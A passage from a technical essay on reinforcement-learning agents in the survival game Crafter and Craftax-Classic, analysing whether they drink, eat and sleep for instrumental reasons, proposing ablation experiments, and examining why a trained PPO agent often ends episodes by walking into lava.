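| RND | no | 52.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Plan2Explore | no | 48.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 47.8% |
| Rainbow | yes | 24.0% | 26.1% | 39.6% | 93.3% |
| PPO | yes | 30.3% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 92.5% |
| DreamerV2 | yes | 80.0% | 17.1% | 53.1% | 92.8% |

RND and Plan2Explore drank in about half of their episodes, more often than Rainbow and PPO, which were getting +1 for it. Evidently, an agent can learn to drink without any reward from the game. But these figures count every episode in which the agent drank at least once. One sip at a full water level counts the same as drinking whenever thirsty, so the figures don't show that RND or Plan2Explore was keeping itself alive.

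The eating rates suggest that they weren't. Both agents ate a cow in less than 1% of episodes, and neither ate ripe plants often enough to show up in the results. A player that never eats dies by about step 400, however much it drinks. Plan2Explore's rates for eating and for defeating monsters are within half a percentage point of random play, although a caption in Hafner's paper describes it as foraging for food and defeating monsters more often "to ensure longer survival".

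The difference between water and cows may reflect difficulty more than need. Lakes don't move, and a single action in front of one changes the number on the screen. An agent has to chase a cow and hit it repeatedly before anything visible happens. The two agents also collected wood in nearly half of their episodes, twice as often as random play, although wood doesn't keep them alive. A general tendency to take actions that change the picture could explain at least some of the drinking.

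Sleep is another case where a high success rate does not imply skill. Random play woke up rested more often than any trained agent. A player can fall asleep as soon as it has lost one point of rest, which happens at step 31. Random play chooses the sleep action once in 17 steps on average, so it soon falls asleep, and the game keeps it asleep for about 11 steps until its rest is full. RND rarely woke up rested, perhaps because the picture goes dark during sleep and offers little that is new.

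### Why a curious agent might still avoid dying

Hafner also gave RND and Plan2Explore, but not the rewarded agents, *non-episodic* critics, which in effect leave the flag c at 1 when the player dies. The critic still counts the novelty that the agent will find in its next episode, so by dying the agent loses only what it loses by starting again. These experiments therefore removed the achievement rewards, the health reward and the finality of death all at once, so they can't show how much any one of them matters.

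Hafner took the non-episodic critic from the RND paper, where Burda and colleagues explain the idea with a player called Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her future reward were zero after a game over, she might become too cautious to try. She actually loses the time it takes to replay the beginning, which she already knows well.

Burda and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of deadly obstacles in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. Agents that received only the novelty reward found more rooms and scored higher when a game over was not final. One run found 21 rooms (the first level has 24). The two groups of agents differed only in how they treated the end of the game, so the comparison isolates the effect of termination. The result fits the idea that final death makes agents more cautious, but they measured exploration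 and score, not how long the player survived.

A curious agent can have a reason to avoid death even when death isn't final. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with no game reward and no signal that an episode had ended. The agents were rewarded for errors in predicting what would happen next. To such an agent, death is "just another transition", to be avoided only if it is boring. It usually was, because it sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well.

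In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict learned to keep the ball in play, which also raises the score. The pattern of bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict as more of them disappear, but when the player runs out of lives, the complete wall returns, and the agent has seen it many times before. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) offers a similar explanation for an agent that learned, without any game reward, to get through more than 30% of a Super Mario level. An agent that enemies keep killing sees only a small part of the game and soon has little left to make it curious.

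Staying alive in these games is instrumental. The agents had no reward for health or survival, and death didn't cut off their future reward, but it did delay the reward they were trained to get. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because it can account for much of an agent's skill by itself. In Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score. They note that earlier experiments without game reward had overlooked this, so some of the skill those experiments credited to curiosity may have come from the end-of-episode signal.

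Curiosity doesn't always favour survival. In the RND paper, the novelty reward jumped at several moments when the player lost a life, so an agent can be rewarded for dying in a new way. The argument that death returns the agent to a familiar start is probably also weaker in Crafter than in Atari games, because an agent that dies in Crafter gets a map it has never seen. It does lose access to the tools, tunnels and ores that it can reach only after a long time alive, but RND and Plan2Explore seldom got that far.

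People can play Crafter without a reward too. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 24 adults and 26 children play a slightly easier version for up to 20 minutes. They explained the controls but gave the players no goal and showed no score. They compared the players with two kinds of agent rewarded only for exploring and a third kind that received Crafter's usual rewards for achievements and health. The adults did better than both kinds of exploring agent on all five measures of exploration. The agents with the usual rewards did better than the exploring agents on most measures, and about as well as the adults on the average number of achievements per episode.

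Adding the game's rewards clearly helped, but Lidayan and colleagues changed the achievement and health rewards together, and their scores don't separate eating and drinking from other achievements. The human players also had knowledge that the agents lacked. More than half of the adults and three quarters of the children had played Minecraft. Recordings of the sessions include "I need meat!" and "i need to drink water", so some players knew what meat and water were for. Another player suggested finding out what happens when you die. A new agent has to learn by trial and error that the blue water squares are connected to the falling number on its screen.

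### When keeping levels steady is the goal

In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, self-maintenance is the goal from the start. This approach began as a theory of how animals learn to meet their needs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review it. Each internal level hᵢ, such as water or body temperature, has an ideal value hᵢ\*, called its set point. The agent's *drive* measures how far its levels are from their set points:

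d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n)

Here H stands for all the levels together, and m and n are constants that the designer chooses. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = d(H before) − d(H after)

With a single level, m = 4 and n = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An agent five points short of water gets 25 − 16 = 9 for its next drink. When it is one point short, it gets 1 − 0 = 1. If it then drinks one point too many, it gets 0 − 1 = −1. The reward depends on how thirsty the agent is, so the tenth drink is worth as much as the first if the agent is equally thirsty. Crafter's reward for the first drink doesn't depend on thirst.

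With a discount factor below 1, collecting as much of this reward as possible is the same as keeping the drive as low as possible over time. If d₀ is the drive at the start and d₁, d₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the rewards add up to

R = (d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The agent can't change d₀, so it can only increase R by reducing the later drives.

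Crafter's health reward is a homeostatic reward for a single level, health, with a set point of nine and a drive equal to a tenth of the missing health points. By the formula above, it is equivalent to a penalty on every step for each missing point, provided that a dead player counts as having zero health forever. The penalty per point is 0.0003 at a discount factor of 0.997 and 0.001 at 0.99. Crafter has no such reward for food, water or rest.

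A homeostatic agent has a reason to drink even if it can't die. It can also learn to act before a need arises. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulation in which a bell rings before an animal is exposed to cold. At first, the animal's temperature drops below its set point every time. With training, it learns to shiver when it hears the bell, which warms it slightly above its set point but leaves it closer to that point once the cold arrives. Planning ahead, such as drinking before a long walk through the mountains, is therefore not enough to show that an agent values survival as a means to something else.

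In early versions of the theory, an agent's levels changed only when it acted, so an agent that had reached its set points could stay there by doing nothing. Hafner found the same weakness in earlier test environments. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) gave their agent levels that drift all the time and two kinds of fatigue, one from moving and one from going without sleep. The agent learned to keep travelling between two resources and to rest in between. It lives much like a Crafter player, but it is rewarded only for its levels, whereas Crafter mostly rewards other things and leaves the agent to learn that it must maintain its levels to get them.

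### Experiments that would separate the causes

To isolate instrumental value in Crafter, an experimenter would train otherwise identical agents while removing the other reasons for self-maintenance. Such experiments are called *ablations*. Four would be enough:

| Change to the training | Remaining reasons to drink |
|---|---|
| No health reward | the first-drink reward and instrumental value |
| No achievement reward for drinking, eating, waking up or killing zombies | the health reward and instrumental value |
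| Both of these changes | instrumental value only |
| Both of these changes, and death costs nothing | none |

The comparison between the last two rows matters most. If agents drink regularly when death ends the episode but stop when death has no consequence, then they were drinking to earn the 17 remaining achievements. If they drink equally often either way, something else is responsible, such as a general tendency to interact with whatever is in front of them.

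Ordinary respawning doesn't remove every penalty for dying, because the player still loses its position and belongings. The game would have to revive the player on the spot, with its belongings and with all its levels full. It would also have to keep a record of which achievements the player had already unlocked. Otherwise an agent could collect the easy ones, die, and collect them again. Burda and colleagues warn of this loophole, so they treat a game over as final for the game's own rewards even where they don't for novelty. An experimenter who kept the health reward would face a similar problem, since Crafter's formula would give the revived player a reward of 0.9 for its restored health.

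The usual success rates record only whether an agent drank at all. Crafter's code also reports how many times the player has drunk and how much water it has left, so an experimenter could check whether agents drink more often as their water runs low. The experimenter could also test whether, with the direct rewards gone, agents trained with a discount factor of 0.997 start drinking earlier than agents trained with 0.99, as the worked example implies.

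Existing experiments cover parts of this list. Burda and colleagues tested the finality of death by itself, but in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player doesn't have to eat or drink. Hafner's experiments in Crafter compare the full reward with none, but also change how death is treated. Other researchers have added a penalty for dying, which strengthens the pressure to survive without showing where it came from. DreamerV3's Minecraft agent already gets no reward for eating, so Hafner and colleagues could have tested the third row of the table by removing the reward of 0.01 per heart and counting how often the agent ate. However, hunger is so mild in Minecraft that the result might not be much help in understanding Crafter.

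## What trained agents do to stay alive

The agents compared in the previous section had only a million steps of training, too few for most survival tactics to appear. With more training, agents hide from zombies, block arrows and grow their own food. Most reports of these tactics come from watching the agents play, and the published counts cover simpler behavior, such as whether the agent drank at all.

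### Shelters, arrows and plantations

Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps on Crafter's normal rewards and looked at how it played. At night it hid from zombies in caves, or dug a cave and closed the entrance with stones. It dodged skeletons' arrows or blocked them with stones, and dug through walls to surprise skeletons from the side. Sometimes it planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit as it ripened. In its first million steps, DreamerV2 ate a ripe plant in only 0.1% of episodes.

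Most of this earns no achievement reward. Sealing a cave on the second night, for example, helps the agent only by saving health and playing time. Hafner does not report how often the 50-million-step agent sealed itself in at night.

*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) describes similar tactics in agents of a different kind. The paper presents a collection of recorded play, and models that learn from it, for Crafter research. To produce the recordings, Park and colleagues trained expert agents for 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, using a version of PPO with memory. Besides the usual rewards, the experts received a penalty of 10 for dying, almost half of what an agent can earn from all 22 achievements together, so they had a strong direct reason to stay alive.

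In one example, an expert with a low rest level built a shelter on water and slept there, away from the zombies that appear on grass at night. In others, the agent sidestepped an arrow, placed a stone in front of one, or waited behind a stone until the shooting stopped. These are single examples too. Park and colleagues wrote software that detects when an agent builds a shelter, flees or blocks an attack. They used it to caption video clips, then kept equal numbers of clips for each kind of event, so the finished set doesn't show how common each tactic was.

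An agent can also learn to build shelters without any reward from the game. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents in Craftax-Classic to seek *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | s),

where Z is the skill that the agent chooses to carry out, S₊ is a later state, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits the outcome reveals about the choice. The maximum is over the sets of skills that the agent could learn. A player that can reliably bring about any one of eight different outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. If everything it does leads to the same outcome, its empowerment is 0.

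Ji and colleagues counted only outcomes in the player's inventory of tools and materials. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent that seeks control over its health might learn a skill that lowers it. One policy learned the skills, and a second learned to reach states from which many skills would work. Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

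Such an agent would lose the tools and materials that give it options if it died, so building a house could be a way to keep control. But placing a stone also removes it from the inventory, so building directly exercises the kind of control that Ji and colleagues rewarded. The timing fits the first explanation better, but the observation is qualitative and doesn't rule out the second.

### How often agents eat, drink and sleep

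In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent for much longer, 100 billion steps, in Craftax-Classic with the game's usual rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows the share of episodes in which their agent did each thing at least once, alongside Hafner's figures for random play and for practised human players in the original Crafter.

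| Player | Drank | Ate a cow | Ate a ripe plant | Killed a zombie | Woke up rested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 9.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 93.6% |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 25.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 91.9% |
| PPO, 10 million | 60.9% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 84.5% |
| PPO, 100 million | 85.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 83.0% |
| PPO, 1 billion | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.3% | 99.2% | 87.6% |
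| PPO, 10 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.3% | 98.3% | 91.5% |
| PPO, 100 billion | 97.2% | 100.0% | 52.8% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Practised humans | 92.0% | 89.0% | 8.0% | 84.0% | 73.0% |

The last two PPO rows come from few episodes. Their percentages fit totals of 59 and 36 episodes, so the drop in drinking from 100% to 97.2% probably reflects a single episode.

The agent learned to eat before it learned to drink. After 10 million steps it ate a cow in 92% of episodes, but in 39% of them it never drank. A player that never drinks can live for about 340 steps, which is long enough to make tools and kill a zombie, so neglecting water may have done the agent little harm at that stage.

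The figures for waking up also show no learning. Random play reached 93.6% through short naps, a higher rate than the PPO agent's at any stage in the table and much higher than people's.

Survival time is better evidence of self-maintenance, because a player can't live long on one drink and one cow. Naderi and colleagues recorded 10,000 new episodes with an agent saved after 10 billion steps. Half of the episodes lasted longer than 632 steps, and surviving that long under Crafter's rules takes roughly ten drinks and one or two cows. Only five reached the limit of 10,000 steps. Most episodes ended with the agent dying in lava, for reasons discussed in the next section.

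The CrafterDojo experts lived much longer than Naderi's agent. Across 20,000 recorded episodes, they survived for 7,887 steps on average, and 69% of the episodes reached the time limit. The experts had memory and a penalty for dying, and Naderi's agent had neither, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

The agents took a long time to learn to survive. Park and colleagues recorded one expert at three stages of its training and taught a separate network to imitate each set of recordings. The network that imitated the expert at 500 million training steps survived for only 436 steps on average, even though the expert had already trained for 500 times as long as Hafner's original protocol allows. The networks that imitated it at 1 billion and 10 billion training steps survived for averages of 5,527 and 7,191 steps.

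The recordings also give a rough measure of sleep: in about 23% of all steps, the player was asleep and the expert's recorded action was to do nothing. Under Crafter's rules, a player loses a point of rest every 31 waking steps and needs about 11 steps of sleep to restore it, so it has to sleep for about 11 of every 42 steps, or 26% of the time, to keep its rest level steady. The experts seem to have slept about as much as they needed to.

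In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often agents ate and drank. They built ForageWorld, a larger and harsher variant of Craftax in which cows appear only in certain places and run out for a while when the player eats them. After training, their agents ate about once every 95 steps, drank about once every 29, and slept 26% of the time. A ForageWorld player can sleep only when its energy is below half, so it can't take the short naps that make waking up easy in Crafter.

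These rates show that the agents kept eating and drinking throughout an episode, but not that the behaviour was instrumental. ForageWorld rewards self-maintenance at every step. The reward is 0.5 when health, food, water and energy are all above half, and falls to −0.3 when all four are below half. An agent trained on this reward, like a homeostatic agent, would have a reason to drink even without the threat of death.

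### Does the critic value water more when the player needs it?

An agent might drink often simply because it likes to interact with lakes, so Naderi and colleagues looked for a link between water and need inside the agent. They used the version saved at 10 billion steps. It has no memory and receives the game as a list of numbers instead of a picture, which makes it easy to edit one feature of a state and leave the rest alone. They ran the water test as follows:

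1. In each of the 10,000 recorded episodes, they looked for moments exactly five steps before the player's water level rose. They took the first one that met their conditions, which included having water in view. This gave them 9,473 states.
2. They made eight versions of each state. Health was either 2 or 9, the water level was either 0 or 9, and the visible water was either still there or replaced with grass.
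3. They ran the critic on all eight versions. For each combination of health and water level, they subtracted its estimate without visible water from its estimate with it. The difference is how much the critic values having that water nearby.
4. They counted a success if this difference was above zero and larger at health 2 and water 0 than at any other combination.

If Δ(h, w) is the difference at health h and water level w, a success means that

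Δ(2, 0) > max{0, Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0), Δ(9, 9)}.

The food test worked the same way, using 9,692 states from shortly before the player ate a cow, but with the food level changed and every cow in view removed. The critic passed in 82.25% of the water states and 83.24% of the food states. If the four differences fell in random order, it would pass at most 25% of the time.

Naderi and colleagues also report how often parts of the condition held:

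| What the critic's estimates showed | Water | Food |
|---|---|---|
| With low health and an empty level, having the resource nearby was better than not having it | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| With low health, it was worth more when the level was empty than when it was full | 98.47% | 99.82% |
| With an empty level, it was worth more at low health than at full health | 85.63% | 83.53% |

The second row shows that the critic almost always took the player's need into account. The third row is closer to a test of whether the danger of death matters. Suppose a player has no water and will never find another lake. At a discount factor of 0.99, reaching this lake is worth about 0.44 in health reward whether the player has two health points or nine, because the weaker player regains seven points and avoids losing two, while the healthy one avoids losing all nine. But without the water, the weaker player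 would die in about 32 steps and lose about 72% of the other reward it could expect. The healthy player would die in about 144 steps and lose only 24%.

A critic that had learned this should value water more at low health, and it did in about 85% of states. Some of the exceptions may not be mistakes, because a player with two health points may soon die of something else, which would make water worth less.

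The test doesn't separate the drink's instrumental value from its direct reward. Because Naderi and colleagues took the first suitable moment in each episode, the player will often have been about to take its first drink, which earns +1. That makes the first row of the table unsurprising. It could also affect the other two rows, because a player about to die of thirst may have no other chance to earn this reward, while a healthy one can earn it later at another lake.

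The test also doesn't show what the agent would do in the edited states. The critic helps to train the policy, but the policy alone chooses the actions during play, and the published test doesn't report its choices. Naderi and colleagues could run the policy on the same eight versions and check whether it becomes more likely to walk towards the water as the player's need grows. Every state in the test comes from just before a real drink or meal, so the results give little evidence about a thirsty player with no lake in sight. They also come from a single training run, so another agent trained in the same way might score differently.

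### Acting on need without foresight

An agent doesn't have to foresee its death to learn to drink when its water is low. PPO can produce this behaviour by passing credit backwards from later rewards. Early in training, the agent dies of thirst many times, and the critic learns to give low estimates to states with no water and little health. Suppose that the agent then happens to drink in such a state. It gets no reward for the drink, but it moves to a state with a higher estimate. PPO measures how much better the step turned out than expected:

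δ = r + γ · v(next state) − v(present state).

If the estimate is 0.5 before the drink and 0.9 after it, δ is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.39. Training then makes drinking more likely in similar states, long before the agent collects any reward the drink made possible.

PPO also gives an action some credit for the δ of later steps, but that credit shrinks quickly. With Naderi's settings, the δ from ten steps later gets about 10% of its full weight, and the δ from twenty steps later gets about 1%. A diamond found 100 steps after a drink therefore has almost no direct effect on how the agent learns to drink. Over many episodes, though, it raises the critic's estimates for earlier and earlier states, including the one right after the drink.

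Training produces a policy that responds to the current state. It takes in the numbers that describe the game and gives a probability to each of the 17 actions, with no separate step in which it predicts that the player will die of thirst. The water test by Naderi and colleagues supports the claim that the critic's estimates depend on water, need and health in roughly the right way. They conclude more broadly that the critic contains an implicit model of the world, but it could make such estimates without being able to predict what happens next.

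Crafter makes it easier to survive without memory because it displays the player's levels. An agent that can see its water level doesn't have to remember when it last drank. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested how much agents rely on this display by hiding the player's levels and belongings. They trained PPO agents for a million steps and compared their Crafter scores, which combine the success rates for all 22 achievements into a number between 0 and 100. Without the display, an agent with no memory scored 6.9 instead of 10.3, and an agent with memory scored 7.7 instead of 10.4. Memory made up for only a small part of the loss. The score covers tools as well as survival, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from failing to drink.

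Once a lake is out of view, an agent without memory can only wander until it sees water again. In ForageWorld, where food is scarce and patchy, PPO agents did much worse when Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the part of the network that carries memory. Agents with memory first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to places they had found. They preferred feeding places where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. The agents had no separate model of the world for simulating the journey, although their behavior looks like planning.

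Imitation can produce long survival without any reward. Park and colleagues' main imitator, which learned from a mixture of two experts' recordings, survived for 6,320 steps on average. It was trained only to predict an expert's next action from what had appeared on the screen. It also had no critic, so nothing in its training measured how bad a death would be. An imitator and an agent trained with rewards can therefore both seal a cave at night, but for different reasons.

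Dreamer agents learn differently because they have a model of the game. In DreamerV3, the model carries a running summary from one step to the next, which gives the agent memory. The model also learns to predict whether the episode will continue, so the policy can practise avoiding imagined lava, arrows and zombies' blows many times without losing another real game. Thirst usually develops too slowly to fit within the 16 imagined steps, so for thirst DreamerV3 depends on its critic much as PPO does.

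The model also affects what the agent learns to represent. PPO's network learns to pick out the water level only if doing so helps it predict reward or choose actions. DreamerV3's model learns to reconstruct everything the agent observes, which gives it a training signal for representing the water level even before thirst has affected the reward. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct observations.

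But DreamerV3 uses imagined futures only in training, to improve its policy. During play it takes each action straight from that policy, as PPO does, so it drinks without first predicting what will follow.

A learned model of the game doesn't seem to be necessary for the more elaborate tactics either. The CrafterDojo experts built shelters and blocked arrows with stones without one, as DreamerV2 did with one. The model may help an agent learn to survive from less experience, since DreamerV2 used these tactics after 50 million steps and the experts trained for 10 billion, although the experts may have learned them long before the end. Hafner's early results also suggested this, because DreamerV2 scored 10.0 after a million steps and PPO only 4.6, but Stanić and colleagues later raised PPO's score to 10.3 by tuning its settings.

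## When trained agents end their own episodes

Naderi and colleagues trained an agent that could eat, drink and sleep well enough to survive for hundreds of steps, but in most of its recorded episodes it then walked into lava. They argue that it did so because it had little reward left to earn, which made ending the episode better than continuing. The arithmetic supports this explanation, but only because of how lava works in the version of Crafter they used.

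### The lava endings

The figures come from the 10,000 recorded episodes described in the previous section, with a median length of 632 steps.

| Episodes | Number | Ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 69.0% |
| Diamond collected | 3,504 | 78.0% |
| No diamond collected | 6,496 | 64.2% |

Almost all the others ended because the player's health ran out.

Naderi and colleagues also looked at the last state before each time the player entered the lava. In 71.84% of these states, the critic predicted a negative return. In 99.2%, the player's food, water or rest level was two or below, and in 57.2% its health was still full. They think the agent recognised that its health would soon decline and ended the episode first.

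The critic's estimates had usually fallen long before that. In one plotted episode, the agent had collected almost every achievement except the diamond by step 300. The estimates started high, dropped to around zero and stayed there until the agent found a diamond at step 610.

This agent has no memory, so it can't keep a count of its achievements. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the player's inventory of tools and materials as a substitute. To test this, they swapped the inventories between an early and a late observation from each episode. The late inventory lowered the critic's estimate for both observations in 89.1% of episodes. The estimates reflect the fact that a player carrying an iron pickaxe has already earned most of what it will earn.

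### Why leaving can pay

Consider a player with full health that has collected all 22 achievements. The only reward it can still get is for regaining health, and it has to lose health first. Suppose it loses a point at step 10 and regains it 26 steps later, at step 36. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Naderi and colleagues used, and with the reward at step 1 counted in full, this adds up to

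−0.1 × 0.99⁹ + 0.1 × 0.99³⁵ ≈ −0.091 + 0.070 = −0.021.

The loss comes before the gain, so discounting shrinks it less. According to Naderi and colleagues, entering lava brings no negative reward, so it is worth 0, which is slightly more than the discounted loss and gain combined.

It is much larger for a player that is running out of water with no lake in sight. If the player has two points of water left and never drinks again, it starts to lose health after about 58 steps and dies after about 186. Losing all nine health points is worth about −0.29 in total. A player that finds a lake avoids this loss, but an agent without memory can't go back to a lake it has left behind. That would explain why the agent so often entered lava with one of its levels nearly empty.

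A wounded player has a reason to heal before it ends its episode. If it has five health points and nothing attacks it, healing completely is worth about 0.22. More than half of the players had full health when they entered the lava, which fits this explanation, though full health may be just as common at other times.

### Most of these episodes were unfinished

The player in this example has collected everything, which was rare in the recorded episodes. The agent found a diamond in 35% of them and ate a ripe plant in about a fifth, so at least four in five episodes ended with at least one achievement unearned. In about 60% of the episodes that ended in lava, the agent had not found a diamond.

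The explanation can still hold if "little reward left" means little reward that the agent can expect soon. Suppose the agent has a 35% chance of finding a diamond 300 steps from now. At a discount factor of 0.99, that chance is worth 0.35 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.017. Losing and regaining a single health point on the way lowers the return by 0.021, which is enough to cancel that gain. A ripe plant is also worth little, because under Crafter's rules a sapling needs more than 300 steps to ripen, which makes it worth less than 0.05 when the agent plants it.

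With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the same chance of a diamond is worth 0.14 and the same health loss subtracts only 0.007. An agent trained with that setting should keep looking for one.

Other agents have trouble with the same two achievements. Matthews and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory in Craftax-Classic for a billion steps. It collected diamonds fairly reliably, ate ripe plants only very rarely, and reliably unlocked every other achievement. *SCALAR*, a 2026 paper on agents that learn and combine skills, reports that several standard agents found a diamond in only 35–40% of Craftax-Classic episodes, although every map contains at least one. *SCALAR* attributes this to the size of the map, which takes longer to search than agents typically survive. If those agents also tend to end their episodes once nothing valuable is near, they die early partly because of the reward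 and not only because the game is difficult.

### Lava in Crafter and in Craftax-Classic

In the original Crafter, a player at full health loses 0.9 in health reward by stepping into lava, because Hafner's source code sets the player's health to zero before calculating the reward for the step.

Naderi and colleagues trained their agent in Craftax-Classic, and they describe lava there as ending the episode without any negative reward. EnvPool includes a C++ port of the games that Matthews and colleagues created, and its documentation lists death and "Classic lava" as separate ways for an episode to end. That would make sense if lava stops the game without first reducing the player's health, though the list doesn't give the reward for either. Matthews and colleagues' description of how Craftax-Classic differs from Crafter covers creatures and terrain but not lava, so a researcher could easily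 assume that lava works the same way in both games.

| | Crafter | Craftax-Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of lava | health drops to zero, which ends the episode | the episode ends |
| Reward for entering at full health | −0.9 | 0 |
| Reward for entering with one health point | −0.1 | 0 |

Whether the explanation can work depends on this difference. As the comparison with homeostatic rewards showed, Crafter's health reward is equivalent to a small penalty on every step for each missing health point, if a dead player counts as missing all nine forever. In the original game, stepping into lava brings the maximum penalty immediately, so no other course of action can be penalized more. Achievements never give negative rewards. An agent in Crafter therefore never gains by stepping into lava, even if it has no reward left to gain by staying alive.

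A finished player in Crafter that is dying of thirst should therefore wait rather than walk into lava. It will lose nine health points either way, but discounting reduces the weight of later losses, so the penalty is about 0.29 for dying of thirst and 0.9 for the lava. In Craftax-Classic, the same player can avoid the whole loss.

If the exhausted-reward explanation is right, the lava endings are specific to Craftax-Classic, and an agent trained for equally long in the original Crafter shouldn't learn them. Testing this in Crafter would be slow, because at the best training speeds that Matthews and colleagues measured, 10 billion steps take about 73 days there and 7 hours in Craftax-Classic. An easier test would be to change Craftax-Classic so that lava takes away as much health reward as it does in Crafter, and train the agent again.

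### Could the deaths be accidents?

Lava and diamonds both occur inside mountains, with lava only in the deeper parts, so an agent searching for diamonds in Crafter will often walk beside lava. The policy gives every action some probability, and training rewards it for varying its choices, so it may sometimes take a step it usually avoids. If an agent had a 1% chance of stepping into lava on each step beside it, it would have a 63% chance of dying within 100 such steps.

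The higher share of episodes that end in lava after the agent finds a diamond could mean that it ends the episode deliberately when little reward remains. But it could also arise because a player that has found a diamond has spent time in the mountains, where there is lava.

The critic's estimates are more informative. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, a 2026 paper about choosing which past experiences an agent should learn from, gives an example of what an accident can look like. In LavaCrossing, a small grid world, the agent has to cross gaps between strips of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. In the state just before a fatal step, the estimated value of the best available action reached 0.760, while the estimate for the fatal step fell to about zero. The agent could still have stepped away and reached the goal.

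Most of the lava endings in Craftax-Classic look different, because the critic predicted a negative return from the position the agent left. Naderi and colleagues also found that the critic nearly always gives a higher estimate when the player is facing a diamond and has the iron pickaxe needed to collect it. Accidents on the way to a visible diamond should therefore mostly be among the 28% of cases, about 1,900 episodes, in which the estimate was not negative. Many of those episodes may well be accidents.

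The other 72% need not be deliberate exits either. When an agent steps into lava, the reward is 0 and the episode ends, so PPO's δ is minus the critic's estimate for the state before the step. If that estimate was 0.5, δ is −0.5 and training makes the step much less likely. If it was 0.01, training makes the step only very slightly less likely. If it was −0.05, δ is +0.05 and training makes the step slightly more likely. An agent trained this way could learn to head for lava, or it could never learn to be careful around lava late in an episode. I think the second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because the agent has to learn so little for it to happen.

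The low food, water and rest levels don't distinguish these possibilities well. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent does best to put off drinking until its water is low, so its water may often be nearly empty throughout the episode. Naderi and colleagues give no comparable figure for moments when the player walked past lava and lived.

The researchers could use the episodes they already have to test whether the agent heads for lava on purpose. If it does, its route should turn towards lava that comes into view when its levels are low. They could also repeat the inventory swap with the policy in place of the critic. If the agent ends the episode because it expects little more reward, giving the player an early inventory just before it enters the lava should make that step less likely.

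All these figures describe one trained agent. Ten thousand episodes are enough to estimate its rate of lava endings, 69%, to within about one percentage point, but they can't show how much that rate would vary if Naderi and colleagues trained the agent again with a different random seed.

### Adding a penalty for death

Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. The penalty applied to deaths, including those in lava, but not to reaching the time limit. They report that this agent no longer ended its episodes in lava and did significantly better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

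The result shows that the agent could learn to avoid lava when it had a reason to. It doesn't show whether the agent had entered lava deliberately to end the episode or through carelessness, because a penalty discourages both.

The comparison is also flawed because the two agents' learning rates, which set how far each update changes the network, differed. Both agents had 10 billion steps of training, but the first was only a tenth of the way through a run of 100 billion. Its learning rate was still at about 90% of its starting value, while the second agent's had fallen to nearly zero. In experiments on the larger Craftax game, Matthews and colleagues saw reward rise faster towards the end of training and attributed this to the learning-rate schedule. Some of the second agent's improvement may have the same cause. Both runs also used the same single seed.

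Park and colleagues carried out a separate test of a death penalty while training the CrafterDojo experts, also in Craftax-Classic and with a discount factor of 0.99. Without a penalty, their expert ended its episodes early once, in their account, it had no more achievements to unlock. A penalty of 10 substantially increased both its episode length and its Crafter score. They don't say whether the unpenalised expert used lava. (It is a coincidence that 69% of the penalised experts' recorded episodes reached the time limit.)

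This makes it less likely that the early endings were a quirk of one training run. It also suggests that the endings don't depend on the agent lacking memory, since the CrafterDojo experts had memory and could in principle keep track of what they had done.

The improvement in score means that the unpenalised expert had left achievements behind. Park and colleagues explain that longer survival gives the agent time to find diamonds and wait for crops. The penalised experts scored 97.82 out of 100 in the recordings, which requires almost every achievement in almost every episode. In this experiment too, the agent stopped while reward was still available, and it needed an extra incentive to stay and collect it.

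A death penalty is equivalent to a payment for every step of life. If the agent dies n steps from now, a penalty of P contributes

−Pγⁿ = −P + P(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

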